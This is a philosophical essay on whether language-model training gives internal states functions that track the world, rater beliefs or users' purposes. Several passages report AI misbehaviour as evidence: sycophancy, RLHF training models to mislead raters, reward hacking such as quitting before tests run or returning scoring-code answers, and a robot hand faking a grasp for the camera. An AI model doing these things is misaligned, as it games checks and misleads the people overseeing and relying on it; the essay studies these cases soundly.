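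## Does training select for tracking the world or for tracking what people say and believe?

If training gives a network's states functions, we still have to find out what those functions are. A state may have helped a model because it tracked which city is Poland's capital, or because it tracked which city people name when they write about Poland's capital. On a teleosemantic theory, what the state represents depends on which of these explains why training selected it.

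### If Poland moved its capital

Williams imagines that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. For a while the news hardly spreads, so most people still complete "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A language model that hasn't been retrained does too. Its answer is now wrong if its task is to name the capital, but still right if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because what people write has barely changed.

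Williams follows Shea and asks which outcomes stabilised the model's behaviour in the past, so that the choice between these tasks isn't arbitrary. In pre-training, the weights change only in response to the gap between the predicted word and the actual one. Whether the likeliest continuation is true makes no difference to the update. Williams concludes that a model that has only been pre-trained has the task of producing probable text, and by that standard "Warsaw" is a success.

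Training the model on newer texts would not necessarily help. Suppose 95% of the relevant sentences written after the move still say "Warsaw" and 5% say "Kraków". A model that gives the two words exactly those probabilities has an average loss, using natural logarithms, of

−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20

A model that gave "Kraków" 95% and "Warsaw" 5% would be better informed about Poland, but its average loss would be

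−0.95 ln 0.05 − 0.05 ln 0.95 ≈ 2.85

Training would push the second model back towards "Warsaw".

The whole model's task does not settle what each of its internal states represents, though. Williams points out that a model could represent the real capitals and then adjust its answer to suit the writer, for example when continuing a text by someone bad at geography. After the move, such a model might have one state for the actual capital and another for how many people have heard the news, and it would still output "Warsaw". A model that had only stored which names tend to occur together would give the same output.

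### Predicting text by tracking what caused it

In the first version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguished a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and the model succeeds at this if it predicts the right tokens often enough. The ultimate functions are the broader things the model does by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately or solving a practical problem. They think only ultimate functions could give a model's states a standard of correctness that involves the world.

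The word "ultimate" suggests a slightly misleading comparison with biology. When a change in haemoglobin let antelopes graze on higher ground, the better pasture came after the improved oxygen uptake and was part of why selection favoured the change. In pre-training, nothing that happens after the prediction affects the weights, so tracking the world can matter only as a means of predicting well. This is not a serious objection, because means can have functions too. Heart valves have the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards because that helps the heart to pump.

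Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from pre-training is that tracking the world is sometimes the most efficient way to reduce prediction error. A model that has to predict the moves in a board game can lower its error by learning the rules and keeping track of the board, as Othello-GPT seems to do. They add that this differs from learning grammar, because pieces and positions are not parts of the notation that records them. They offer the argument tentatively and only for limited domains. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) is more optimistic, and argues that we should take seriously the hypothesis that language models track truth, because tracking it is useful in so many contexts.

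Tracking a hidden cause can reduce the information a model needs to store to predict text. Suppose a town's news for any given day may or may not contain each of ten phrases, such as "took an umbrella" and "match postponed". A model would need 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 numbers to store the probability of every combination. If each phrase depends only on whether it rained, 21 numbers are enough: one for the probability of rain, and two for each phrase (its probability with and without rain). A model with a state for rain could use this smaller set, and would probably also make better predictions for days not covered in its training data.

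Pre-training should favour states about the world where many people write independently about the same fact, and states about opinion where writers copy one another or share a mistake. Suppose ten people each look out of their own window and write a phrase about the rain. The hidden cause their phrases share is the rain itself. If one reporter wrote all ten phrases without going outside, the shared cause would be her belief about the weather. Once the model had a good estimate of that belief, information about whether it really rained would not improve its predictions of her words. The Kraków case is a shared mistake, because everyone who writes "Warsaw" learned the same outdated fact.

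*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), is much more sceptical. It argues that current models have significant trouble meeting the teleosemantic condition about selection history. It concludes that the activation vectors and features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, the facts about which words occur together.

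This is plausible for word2vec, whose training task is to predict a word's neighbours, but it seems a hasty conclusion for language models. The loss measures only how well the model predicts, so tracking co-occurrence and tracking the rain are both just means of lowering it, and the first has no automatic advantage. Training kept whichever improved the predictions more, and that could differ between board games, weather and capital cities.

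### What preference tuning strengthens

Coelho Mollo and Millière's stronger argument is about post-training. In their example, human judges see two answers to the same question and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods in it. Developers then train the model on these choices by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Let x be the question, y⁺ the answer the judges preferred and y⁻ the one they rejected. Let π(y | x) be the probability the model now gives to an answer, and π₀(y | x) the probability it gave before this stage. For each pair, the algorithm tries to lower

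L = −log σ( β [ log (π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ] )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

At the start, both ratios are 1, so the part in square brackets is 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. If β is 0.5 and the model doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to about 0.41. DPO therefore strengthens whatever in the network raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and it makes the largest changes for pairs where the model has moved furthest in the wrong direction.

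Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that if a state helps the model give true answers because it carries information about the world, preference tuning keeps it for that reason, and the state then has the function of carrying that information. Williams agrees that preference tuning changes the model's task. He says pre-training cannot penalise a falsehood that is a probable continuation of the text, whereas preference tuning selects against inappropriate answers because they are inappropriate.

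However, the formula has no term for truth, which affects the loss only through the judges' choice of which answer becomes y⁺. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* describes the argument as about outputs "labelled as true", and labels can be mistaken. If the judges haven't heard that Poland's capital has moved, they will prefer "Warsaw", and DPO will strengthen that answer exactly as it would if the answer were correct. Williams's own example therefore counts against his general conclusion about preference-tuned models.

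The ICML paper similarly objects that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs. Cojocariu adds that teleosemantics became credible as an account of animals that were selected for feeding and fleeing successfully. He thinks it loses its explanatory force when the selection criterion is adequate language, because the model's selection history is then connected to the world only through the raters.

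Patrick Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines*, first published in 2021, had already divided language systems by the tasks they perform. He argued that a plain language model performs only linguistic tasks, so it cannot represent the concrete objects and properties that people talk about. A chatbot is a better candidate for representing them because it may perform tasks that concern the world outside language. Its lack of senses need not stop it from sharing our concepts, because people share concepts through language too. Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he could still think about elms because others in his community could tell them apart.

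Butlin's argument shows how a chatbot could have the same concept of an elm as we do, provided that it has a task involving elms. The argument does not settle whether preference tuning gives the chatbot such a task. A chatbot that helps someone choose a tree for her garden has done well if the tree thrives. But if its training depended on a rater who only read the advice, whether the tree thrived did not affect which behavior the training reinforced.

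In the first version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggested that a prompt could supply a function that lasts for one conversation. If the prompt contains an instruction to answer truthfully, or examples of truthful answers, the model's outputs have a standard to meet, and whether they meet it depends on the world. But a selected-effects function also requires that some state persist because it met the standard, and none does, since the model's weights stay the same however well it answers.

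### Ninety right answers out of a hundred

Suppose raters choose between a true and a false answer to each of 100 questions, and they choose the true one 90 times. A model that always gives the true answer will agree with the raters on 90 questions, while a model that always gives the answer the raters believe will agree on all 100. If training could produce either model equally easily, it would favour the second.

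What training selects for depends on the kind of mistakes the raters made on the other ten questions. If the mistakes are random slips, such as a tired rater clicking the wrong button, a model can't predict them from the questions. No model can then agree with the raters on more than 90% of new questions on average, and a model that tracks the truth will reach 90%, so training doesn't favour tracking belief over tracking truth. Suppose instead that six of the ten mistakes are common misconceptions and four are slips. A model that has learned the misconceptions will agree with the raters on 96% of new questions on average, while a model that tracks the truth will still agree on 90%. Training can therefore select for tracking people's beliefs over tracking the truth only where their mistakes are predictable.

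Even a model that has learned every misconception may contain a state that tracks the truth. It could have a second state that is active on questions people tend to get wrong, and reverse the first state's answer whenever the second is active. The first state alone would earn 90 points, and the second would add the rest. Training would then have kept the first state because it tracked the facts, even though the model's answers followed the raters. Williams describes the same kind of mechanism for a model imitating someone who knows little geography.

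The ICML paper's conclusion is therefore too general if it means that preference tuning redirects every state. The example supports only the narrower claim that, on questions where raters are predictably wrong, preference tuning gives no state the function of making the model's answers true. Where raters are right, or wrong only at random, training would have kept the same states under either of the two proposed rationales.

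The paper also argues that a model doesn't need representations directed at the world to be competent about it, at least where understanding is concerned. Good answers therefore don't prove that a model has such representations. If people's beliefs about medicines are mostly accurate, a model that represents only those beliefs will usually give accurate advice. When the beliefs are false, its advice would differ from that of a model that represents the medicines themselves.

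### Models that agree with their users

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it tells people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that both people and the reward models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. They also found that assistants often abandoned a correct answer when the user merely questioned it.

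An incident in April 2025 suggests how much the source of the reward matters. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too flattering. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it thought this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because several things changed at once, we can't isolate the effect of the ratings, but the result is what we would expect if states that track approval become stronger when training rewards approval more.

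Jiaxin Wen and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They had people judge a model's answers under time pressure, before and after the model was trained on human feedback. Training made the answers more convincing without making the model better at the tasks, so it clearly favoured something other than truth. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about a long passage and by 18 points for programming problems.

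In these experiments, it is more accurate to say that training selected for whatever wins raters' approval than for matching their beliefs. That includes agreeing with them, persuading them, and often being right. A rater has no opinion about most programs until she reads them, and a confident explanation can create the belief that earns the reward. The ICML paper's phrase "human beliefs" suggests instead that the beliefs already exist and the model learns to match them.

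Sycophancy also doesn't show that a model no longer represents the truth. A model that gives the right answer and then abandons it must have been able to produce it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) examined the internals of models in such cases and concluded that a user's stated opinion overrides learned knowledge in the deeper layers. This fits the two-state model from the previous example better than a model that has only ever represented opinions.

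### Rewards from programs, proofs and robots

The truth of a vervet's eagle call depends, as Papineau explains, on whether the other monkeys' response to the call would help them survive, not on a judge. Training comes closer to this when something acts on the model's output and the result of that action determines the reward.

Developers call this training with verifiable rewards, but the name covers two different arrangements. In one, a program compares the model's answer with a stored answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct final answers and for using the right format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Stored answers to competition problems are nearly always correct, so in mathematics the rewarded answer is nearly always the true one. But the stored answer still comes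 from a person. If the stored answer for the capital of Poland is "Warsaw", a model that answers "Kraków" gets no reward.

In the other arrangement, a computer runs the code the model wrote and checks what it does. The reward depends on an event in the world, though one inside a computer, and not on anyone's opinion of the code. Training could therefore keep a state because it tracks what a program will do. The example of the 100 questions still applies, however. Suppose that in 10 of 100 programming tasks the tests are faulty, and reject the right program while accepting a particular wrong one. A model that writes correct programs passes 90 times, while one that writes whatever the tests accept passes 100 times. Replacing the raters with a program has removed human belief, but what earns the reward still differs from what the developers wanted.

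Models do exploit this gap, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a model that learned during training to make its programs quit before the tests could run, which counted as passing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported the same year that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research tasks. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a faster program, but it found the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returned that.

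*ImpossibleBench* (2025) comes closest to a test of the selection rationale. It changes the tests in programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions, and a model can pass only by ignoring those instructions. A model whose training had given it only the function of following the instructions should fail these tests, but GPT-5 passed more than half of them in some versions. Even so, the models seem to carry information about what people want as well. When METR asked o3 whether behaviour like its own would match the user's intentions, o3 consistently said no.

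Proof checkers are harder to exploit. Lean, for example, accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from its rules, and Google DeepMind has trained a system called AlphaProof on proofs that Lean accepted. But the problem has to be translated into Lean's language, and the translation can be wrong. Lean evaluates 2 − 3 as 0 when the numbers are natural numbers, so a careless translation can turn a hard problem into an easy one, and the model gets the same reward for proving it. More generally, informational theories already have trouble explaining how people represent numbers, because numbers don't cause anything, and a good source of reward doesn't solve that problem.

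Robots look like the clearest case of selection by the world, but whether they are depends on how developers train the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that some internal states of recent robot models, such as Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, persist because they help the robot bring about a certain result. But much robot training is imitation, in which the model learns to reproduce the movements a person made while operating the robot remotely. If the operator grasps a cup in 90 of 100 recordings and fumbles it in the other 10, a model that reproduces the predictable fumbles will have a lower error than one that grasps the cup every time. Imitation therefore has the same problem as pre-training on text, because it rewards the model for matching what people did rather than for succeeding at the task.

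The problem is much smaller when the reward depends on what happens to the cup. In late 2025, Physical Intelligence described a model that also learned from its robots' own successes and failures. But someone or something still has to detect the success. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot hand on people's judgements of short video clips. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. People were judging the physical result, but they saw it from one angle, so training favoured the appearance of a grasp.

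It is also risky to assume that training strengthened a state because of what the reward measured. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with correct rewards, and its score on a set of mathematics problems rose by 29.1 percentage points. When they gave out the rewards at random, the score still rose by 21.4 points. They found that training had made the model reason in the style of computer code much more often, a tendency it already had and that happened to suit it. Because the rewards in the second run were random, whatever that run strengthened was not strengthened for leading to true answers.

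Other model families often showed no such gains, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a likely reason. Qwen2.5 could often complete the test problems from a fragment, so it had probably seen them during pre-training. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards reliably improved performance. Together, the two papers give researchers a practical way to study selection rationales, which is to repeat the training with the rewards shuffled. If a state becomes just as strong as it did with the original rewards, the fact that it tracks the truth does not explain why training strengthened it.

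### The frog's proxy and the model's proxy

Selection also acted on the frog through a proxy, since its visual system has never responded to nutrition itself. Williams, following Shea, nevertheless says that the frog's habit of snapping stabilised because little black flying things tended to be flies, or nutritious. If a frog's state can be about food when it responds only to dark specks, perhaps a model's state can be about capital cities when it responds only to words.

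The comparison works well for the model's inputs but less well for its reward. Text about Poland gives the model information about Poland, much as light gives the frog information about flies. The frog uses dark specks as a proxy to detect flies, but catching black paper gave it no food, so frogs whose snapping brought in more food did better than frogs that merely hit more dark specks. A model gets the full reward for a false answer that the raters believe and none for a true answer that they reject, so the raters affect which of its states survive training.

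A defender can reply that there are also steps between food and reproductive success. Food benefits a frog only if the frog digests it, and we don't conclude that the frog represents digestion. Perhaps the raters' approval is just the step by which true answers lead to reward. This reply is good when the raters' mistakes are unpredictable, because the model then has nothing better to track than the truth. It fails for common misconceptions, where training rewards tracking what the raters believe and penalises tracking the facts.

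Animals that learn from rewards are a closer comparison than the frog. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would learn to do things for saccharin, which is sweet but not nourishing. The taste for sweetness presumably evolved because sweet things usually contain sugar, but within the rat's lifetime, sweetness strengthens the habit. Philosophers who base functions on learning have to decide whether the rat's new state is about food or about something sweet. If they choose sweetness, they should say something similar about raters' approval. If they choose food, they can justify it only by appealing to the evolutionary history behind the reward, and a language model's reward has no such history, because developers choose the raters and write the tests for their own reasons.

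### Is it principled to say that training selects for truth?

This change allows a state to have the function of tracking the world even when the world affected the weights indirectly, through a loss, a rater or a test. There are reasons to accept it that don't depend on AI. A pupil can learn history from a teacher who marks her answers right or wrong, and what she learns is about Napoleon, even though the marks depended on the teacher's beliefs. Any theory that allows learning to establish functions has to explain this. The analogy is imperfect, because the pupil can also discover that her teacher was wrong.

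Allowing such functions also keeps representation useful for explaining why models succeed, as long as the theory lets researchers use evidence to decide whether a given state represents the world or what people approve of. If they assumed that every state represents the world, they would have to treat a sycophantic answer as a malfunction, even though some of the training rewarded it. Assuming that every state represents approval would leave them unable to explain why a model that agrees with a mistaken user sometimes still contains the correct answer.

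The theory risks giving states too much content. The textbooks that the raters read at school, for example, helped shape their beliefs and so helped determine the rewards. If every earlier cause of a reward counted as part of the selection rationale, a state about Warsaw would also be about textbooks. The theory can avoid this by counting a condition only if tracking it affected which states training kept.

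This requirement also makes the modification testable. Researchers could invent a set of facts and train two copies of a model on them, one with raters who make random mistakes and one with raters who share a few misconceptions. The first copy should develop states that track the invented facts. In the second copy, either those states should track the misconceptions, or the copy should develop additional states that correct for them. Editing the activations would show which had happened. If both copies developed the same states, the raters' beliefs would not have mattered.

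When the reward depends on the result of running code or moving a cup, Shea's and Dretske's theories need only the small changes that let them count training as learning from feedback. A theory needs little more to cover states about a game board, if it already gives functions to means as well as ends. It would need a large change to imply that all of a preference-tuned model's states about the world have the function of tracking the truth. The effects that training selected do not support this claim for questions that raters predictably get wrong, so the function would have to come from something else, such as the instruction to judge answers by their accuracy.

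## Can the purposes of designers and users supply the functions instead?

In Williams's story about Poland, a model that outputs "Warsaw" after the capital has moved to Kraków is doing what pre-training selected it to do. But someone who asks because she has business with the Polish government will travel to the wrong city. Perhaps her purpose, or the purpose of the company that offers the model, is enough to make the answer a mistake. Williams defends a view of this kind in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 ESPP meeting. Etiological functions depend on history, as selected-effects functions do, and metasemantics is the study of what gives something its meaning.

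This is a new direction for Williams, who used training to determine a model's task in his paper on structural correspondence. He doesn't seem to have published the full argument yet. His PhilPeople page listed nine publications in June 2026, none of them a paper on this proposal. He also belongs to *Functions and Representations in AI Systems*, a research programme at Denmark's Pioneer Centre for AI that lists the role of user and designer intentions among its open questions.

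### Parts with jobs that nobody gave them

Williams starts with the function of the whole system. An AI system has a deployment function to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training rewarded only next-token prediction.

A component then has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F. Suppose a hospital uses a chatbot to recommend doses, and one direction in its activation space carries information about whether the patient is a child, which the chatbot uses to lower the dose for children. The direction therefore has the deployment function of carrying that information, and it misrepresents a patient when it leads the later layers to treat a child as an adult.

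Clint Hurshman rejects the inference from a system's function to the functions of its components. As Williams reports his 2024 argument, the parts of an opaque network get no functions from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the parts work. A bicycle designer adds brake pads because she believes they will slow the wheel, and that belief connects the pads to her purpose. Nobody had such a belief about the chatbot's direction for children when training produced it.

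Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater. In 2017, Marie Jackson and colleagues traced this durability to minerals that form plate-like structures resistant to fracture. The Romans could not have conceived of these structures, but Williams holds that the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how the concrete did what the builders wanted.

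A selected-effects theory can explain the example too, so it is less decisive than it looks. Roman builders kept using volcanic ash in harbours because earlier structures made with it had survived, so the minerals were there partly because of their effects. To separate purpose from history, we'd have to consider the first builder who tried the ash. On Williams's view, the minerals had their function as soon as they helped that builder's breakwater to last, whereas on a historical view they gained it only when builders repeated the recipe because it had worked. It is hard to have a firm intuition about which view is right.

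A better argument against Hurshman is that if functions are supposed to help explain failures, it shouldn't matter when engineers discover what a component does. Suppose the hospital's engineers discover the direction for children and decide to keep it in the next version. They now have the beliefs that Hurshman requires. But the direction had the same effects the day before, and a failure then would have harmed the same child. Hurshman could still insist that contributing to a purpose is different from being meant to contribute to it. Williams therefore has to show that a component can fail by some standard, and not merely that it has effects.

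### Can a broken component still have its function?

Williams says an account of functions in AI systems should be normative, allow for misrepresentation, and be relevant to what interpretability researchers want to explain. He thinks historical functions meet only the first two requirements.

He explains the first requirement by comparison with Cummins's role functions. On Cummins's account, a part's function is its contribution to some activity of the system, and which activity counts depends on what we want to explain. The heart's function is to pump if we are explaining circulation, and to thump if we are explaining how a doctor with a stethoscope detects a faulty valve. Role functions suit interpretability because researchers can find them by editing a model and observing what changes. But the account does not imply that the system is supposed to perform the activity, so a part that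 stops contributing has merely taken on a different role.

Deployment functions combine Cummins's method of finding out what a part does with a purpose that the system is supposed to serve. According to Williams, a component malfunctions when it fails to make its characteristic contribution to this purpose.

But his definition gives a component a function only if the component contributes. Suppose someone rounds the weights of the hospital's model so coarsely that the direction no longer distinguishes children from adults. The direction then no longer contributes by carrying that information, so on a literal reading it has lost the function and can't be malfunctioning. Defenders of selected effects make this objection to Cummins.

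A component could have the function of doing what it normally does, as the word "characteristic" suggests. This works for a component that makes an occasional error, but in the rounded model the direction never makes its normal contribution. It made that contribution only before the rounding, or makes it in other copies, and we count it as the same component because of where the developers copied it from. The proposal therefore depends on history, although not necessarily a history of selection. A historical theory offers the simpler explanation that the direction still has the function for which training kept it.

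Williams says that a component with the function of carrying information about something misrepresents it if it fails to carry that information. This is too broad, since a fuel gauge with no power carries no information about the tank but doesn't misrepresent it. To misrepresent the tank, the gauge has to give a wrong reading, such as "full" when the tank is half empty. Historical theories need the same correction, so the problem is no reason to prefer them.

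Purposes help in the cases that training left unresolved. Suppose a model has a state that agrees with what most people believe about each of 100 claims, and 90 of these beliefs are true. When people use the model to check facts, it gets 90 claims right and 10 wrong. The state's match with the truth can explain why some answers succeed and others fail, because it holds in exactly the 90 cases where the model succeeds, while the match with popular belief holds in all 100. If we assign content by what explains success, as Shea does, the state represents whether each claim is true and misrepresents 10 of them.

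If the standard came instead from training that rewarded agreement with popular belief, the state would correctly represent that belief every time, and there would be no failures to explain. Williams's definition needs Shea's condition to get the more useful result, because "contributes by" could describe either kind of information. With that condition added, deployment functions supply a standard of truth for questions that the raters predictably get wrong, which preference tuning could not do.

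### What researchers want to explain

Williams's main argument is about the third requirement. Interpretability researchers attribute representations to predict failures, reduce harmful behaviour and build models that serve people better. They usually want to explain how components affect performance on the tasks people now use the model for, which may differ from what training rewarded. The hospital, for example, wants to know which states lead to wrong doses, and it gains little from learning that one of them correctly represents how people discuss doses online.

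However, researchers who want to predict failures also need to know what training rewarded. Some coding models pass faulty tests by ignoring their instructions. A researcher who knew only what users wanted would have no reason to expect this failure over any other, but one who also knew that training had rewarded passing tests could predict it. Williams could reply that training helps to cause the failure without determining what any state represents. But a defender of historical functions can similarly reply that users may call an answer a failure without their purposes determining what any state represents.

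A more serious problem is that some states may serve aims that nobody gave the model. When METR found o3 returning an answer that the scoring code had already computed, the model presumably relied on information about where that answer was. Suppose it had a state that carried this information and was useful only for cheating. The state would not help the model write faster programs, which was the task, so on Williams's definition it would have no deployment function and therefore no content. Yet its information would explain how the model cheated. If training had rewarded similar shortcuts, then on a historical theory the state could count as representing the answer's location. Safety researchers particularly want to explain this kind of behaviour, so the third requirement does not clearly favour deployment functions.

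### The same model as fact-checker and novelist

Suppose a newspaper uses the model whose state matches popular belief to check facts, and a novelist uses an identical copy to write dialogue for ordinary people. The novelist succeeds if her characters say what such people would believe. The state helps her with all 100 claims, so its match with popular belief explains her success. By the same reasoning as before, the state in her copy represents what people believe.

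The two copies might then process the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, with exactly the same weights, inputs and activations. The newspaper's copy would misrepresent the claim as true, while the novelist's copy would correctly represent it as widely believed. Many other states, such as those for grammatical number, would have the same content in both copies.

Such a change of content is ordinary for instruments. Air pressure falls before a storm and falls with height, so a low barometer reading can indicate bad weather to a sailor and altitude to a climber. Nobody thinks the needle has to mean just one of these. If network states are like needles, Williams can accept that their content depends on how people use the network.

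The case is harder when a single copy has two purposes at once. His definition counts the purposes of designing, deploying and using a model, and these can differ. If a company offers the model for factual questions and a customer uses it to write a novel, both purposes apply to the same conversation, so the state about the Great Wall is both wrong and right. A purpose can also be added after the text is written. If a student copies a line of the novel into an essay a year later, it would be odd for the activations that produced the line to become mistaken then.

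Williams could exclude later purposes by counting only those that people have when the model runs. When people have different purposes at the same time, he'd do best to say that the state represents truth relative to one purpose and belief relative to the other. But then we can't say what the state represents without saying for whom. The difference in content also can't explain how the two copies compute their outputs, because they compute them identically. It explains only how well the outputs serve different people. On a historical theory, identical copies with the same training represent the same thing, whoever uses them.

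### Is the content borrowed?

A purpose is always a purpose to do something, so it already has content. A theory that relies on purposes therefore can't explain how content first arises. In a footnote, *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* (Hundertmark, 2023) raises a related worry about a theory on which functions depend partly on our explanatory interests. Such a theory fits badly with a project that explains all contentful states, including interests, in terms of functions.

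The objection is clearer with canaries, which coal miners used to carry underground because carbon monoxide made the birds collapse before it harmed people. A canary therefore had the deployment function of warning miners about the gas, and its blood contributed by absorbing the gas and so carrying information about it. If we applied Williams's definitions to the bird, its blood would have the function of carrying that information. But the canary did not represent carbon monoxide in the way that a frog represents its prey. If the blood represented the gas at all, it did so only for the miners.

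The same seems true of the chatbot, because the standard by which it misrepresents a patient belongs to the hospital.

One part of the best reply is that, as with testimony, the theory isn't circular if people's purposes already have content from evolution and learning.

The other is that people supply much less than the objection suggests. They supply the goal, but they don't decide which internal state carries which information or how it helps. The word "Troy" means Troy because people follow a convention, but no convention governs a direction in layer 12 of a chatbot, so every researcher who labels it could be wrong. Researchers have to discover what the direction contributes to the chatbot's task, as Jackson and colleagues discovered what the minerals did in the concrete.

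This reply answers the charge of circularity and shows that the content is not simply whatever an interpreter says it is. But the content still derives from the purposes of designers and users. That may not matter to someone who wants to know why a chatbot gives wrong doses, but a different theory is needed to settle whether a network can represent things as a frog does, independently of anyone's purposes.

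### Functions without history or purposes

Other philosophers have tried to remove history from teleosemantics without bringing in anyone's intentions. For Bence Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. For Timothy Schroeder, functions come from regulation. The body's temperature control, for example, detects departures from a goal state and corrects them, and whatever is regulated in this way has the function of doing what the corrections move it towards. On his account, a brain state represents prey if it has the function of varying with the presence of prey. Schroeder designed the theory partly so that Swampman could have representations.

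Hundertmark argues that all such theories face a dilemma, because they rely on dispositions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film won't dissolve in water, but it is still disposed to, because it would dissolve under standard conditions. Schroeder's theory requires the visual system to be disposed to correct a state that doesn't match the world, and Nanay's requires some system in the brain to be disposed to increase fitness when the state is accurate. Both dispositions depend on the rest of the body and the surroundings.

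If the actual surroundings count, states lose their content too easily. In total darkness, the visual system can't correct its states, so a person hallucinating in the dark would have no visual representations. An animal in a sheltered breeding programme may be unable to do anything that increases its fitness, so on Nanay's theory the states that guide its actions would have no content. If only standard conditions count, something has to determine which conditions are standard. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible answer is that they are the conditions in which everything works as designed, and that design in organisms is a historical notion tied to selection, so the theory would depend on history after all. He extends the dilemma to Mark Bauer's theory, which is based on Cummins's role functions.

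Deployment functions also depend on surroundings. Suppose the hospital's chatbot receives messages in a language it handles badly, and its direction for children stops working. If only the present circumstances count, the direction has lost its function and its errors are not misrepresentations. Williams can appeal to standard conditions more easily than Schroeder or Nanay, because he already accepts that design matters and wants only to avoid relying on training history. The hospital bought the chatbot to advise on patients whose messages it can read, and that purpose determines which conditions are standard. But this answer makes the content depend even more on people's purposes.

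A defender of ahistorical theories could instead define standard conditions without appealing to history or purposes. The LessWrong forum post *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* suggests that an artefact's own compensating mechanisms can define what counts as broken. If these mechanisms all work to keep the artefact connected to the same object, losing that object is a failure, even if no designer explicitly intended this. The proposal resembles Schroeder's and suits a device that tracks a target. It applies less easily to a chatbot, which usually has no mechanism for checking its state for a patient's age against the patient's actual age.

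Cameron Buckner's "A Forward-Looking Theory of Content" (2022) grounds content in an agent's capacity to detect its own errors, through failed predictions, and to represent the world better as a result. Suppose a young bird avoids hoverflies because they look like wasps. It eats one by accident, finds that it doesn't sting, and begins to tell the two apart. As the bird learns, the internal state that triggers avoidance comes to track wasps more closely, which is a reason to say that the state was about wasps all along and that avoiding hoverflies was an error. Because the standard of correctness comes from the bird's own learning, the content doesn't depend on the purposes of a designer or user.

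To apply this account to a language model, we need to know what the model's future learning would correct. Its weights usually stay fixed during use. If developers resumed pre-training, the corrections would move its states towards whatever predicts text, while further preference tuning would move them towards whatever raters approve of. A state's present content might then depend on which kind of training the developers happened to do next.

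The account applies more fully to models that act. A coding model may write a program, run it, read the error message and revise its assumption about what a function returns. It has detected a mistake by comparing its expectation with what the program did. The correction may last only for that session, but it gives at least some states a standard that depends on neither past training nor the user's opinion. But this standard covers only the states that such feedback reaches, so the state about the Great Wall would still lack one in a model that never checks. Hundertmark's dilemma also seems to apply, because whether a system would correct a state depends on the system's circumstances.

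### The size of the change and the case for it

There are strong reasons, independent of AI, to think that purposes can supply functions. Preston observes in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype* that people commonly regard human intentions as necessary for an artefact to have a function, whereas theories of biological function have to do without them. A prototype that has never worked has no history of success, but it is clear what it is supposed to do. These reasons support assigning functions to the whole artefact more directly than they support assigning contents to its internal states, although instruments such as fuel gauges provide some precedent for the latter.

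Basing functions on the purposes of designers and users preserves part of the reason for positing representations. It explains why a model's answers serve or fail its users, but not why the model has the states it does. It also leaves out states that help a model pursue aims nobody gave it.

Basing functions on the purposes of designers and users limits content better than Harding's stipulated tasks do, because an observer can't simply invent a purpose. Someone has to design, deploy or use the system for that purpose, and a component has to contribute to it. If a gambler uses a chatbot to predict lottery numbers, nothing in the chatbot carries information about next week's draw, so none of its states represents the draw. The canary example shows that this limit is still too loose for anyone who wants contents that belong to the system itself.

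Experiments can refute claims about what a component contributes. If the chatbot recommended the same doses after researchers removed its direction for children, the direction would not have the function we attributed to it. But such experiments test only the part of the account that comes from Cummins. Changing someone's purpose changes nothing inside the model, so no experiment on the network could distinguish a deployment function from a role function.

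Replacing training history with the purposes of designers and users is a large change to any theory based on selected effects, including Millikan's and Neander's. Adding those purposes to training history would be a smaller change. Shea already accepts deliberate design as an alternative to stabilisation, and Millikan allows a maker's intentions to give an artefact derived functions, so both could add deployment functions with at most a medium change, provided that they treated the resulting content as derived. The addition is also easier to justify, because it lets the hospital call a dose wrong by its own standard and still lets researchers ask what training selected the state to do.

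## When do the modifications amount to a different theory?

Someone who keeps widening a theory's conditions may end up with a different theory under the old name. Some philosophers would rather start again with a theory made for networks. In *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Coelho Mollo presents a dilemma for this approach. If the new theory still explains content by information and selection, it may turn out to be the old theory with changes. If it doesn't, it may fall outside the kind of explanation that cognitive scientists give. Researchers would then need some other justification for using cognitive-science methods, such as ablation, on networks.

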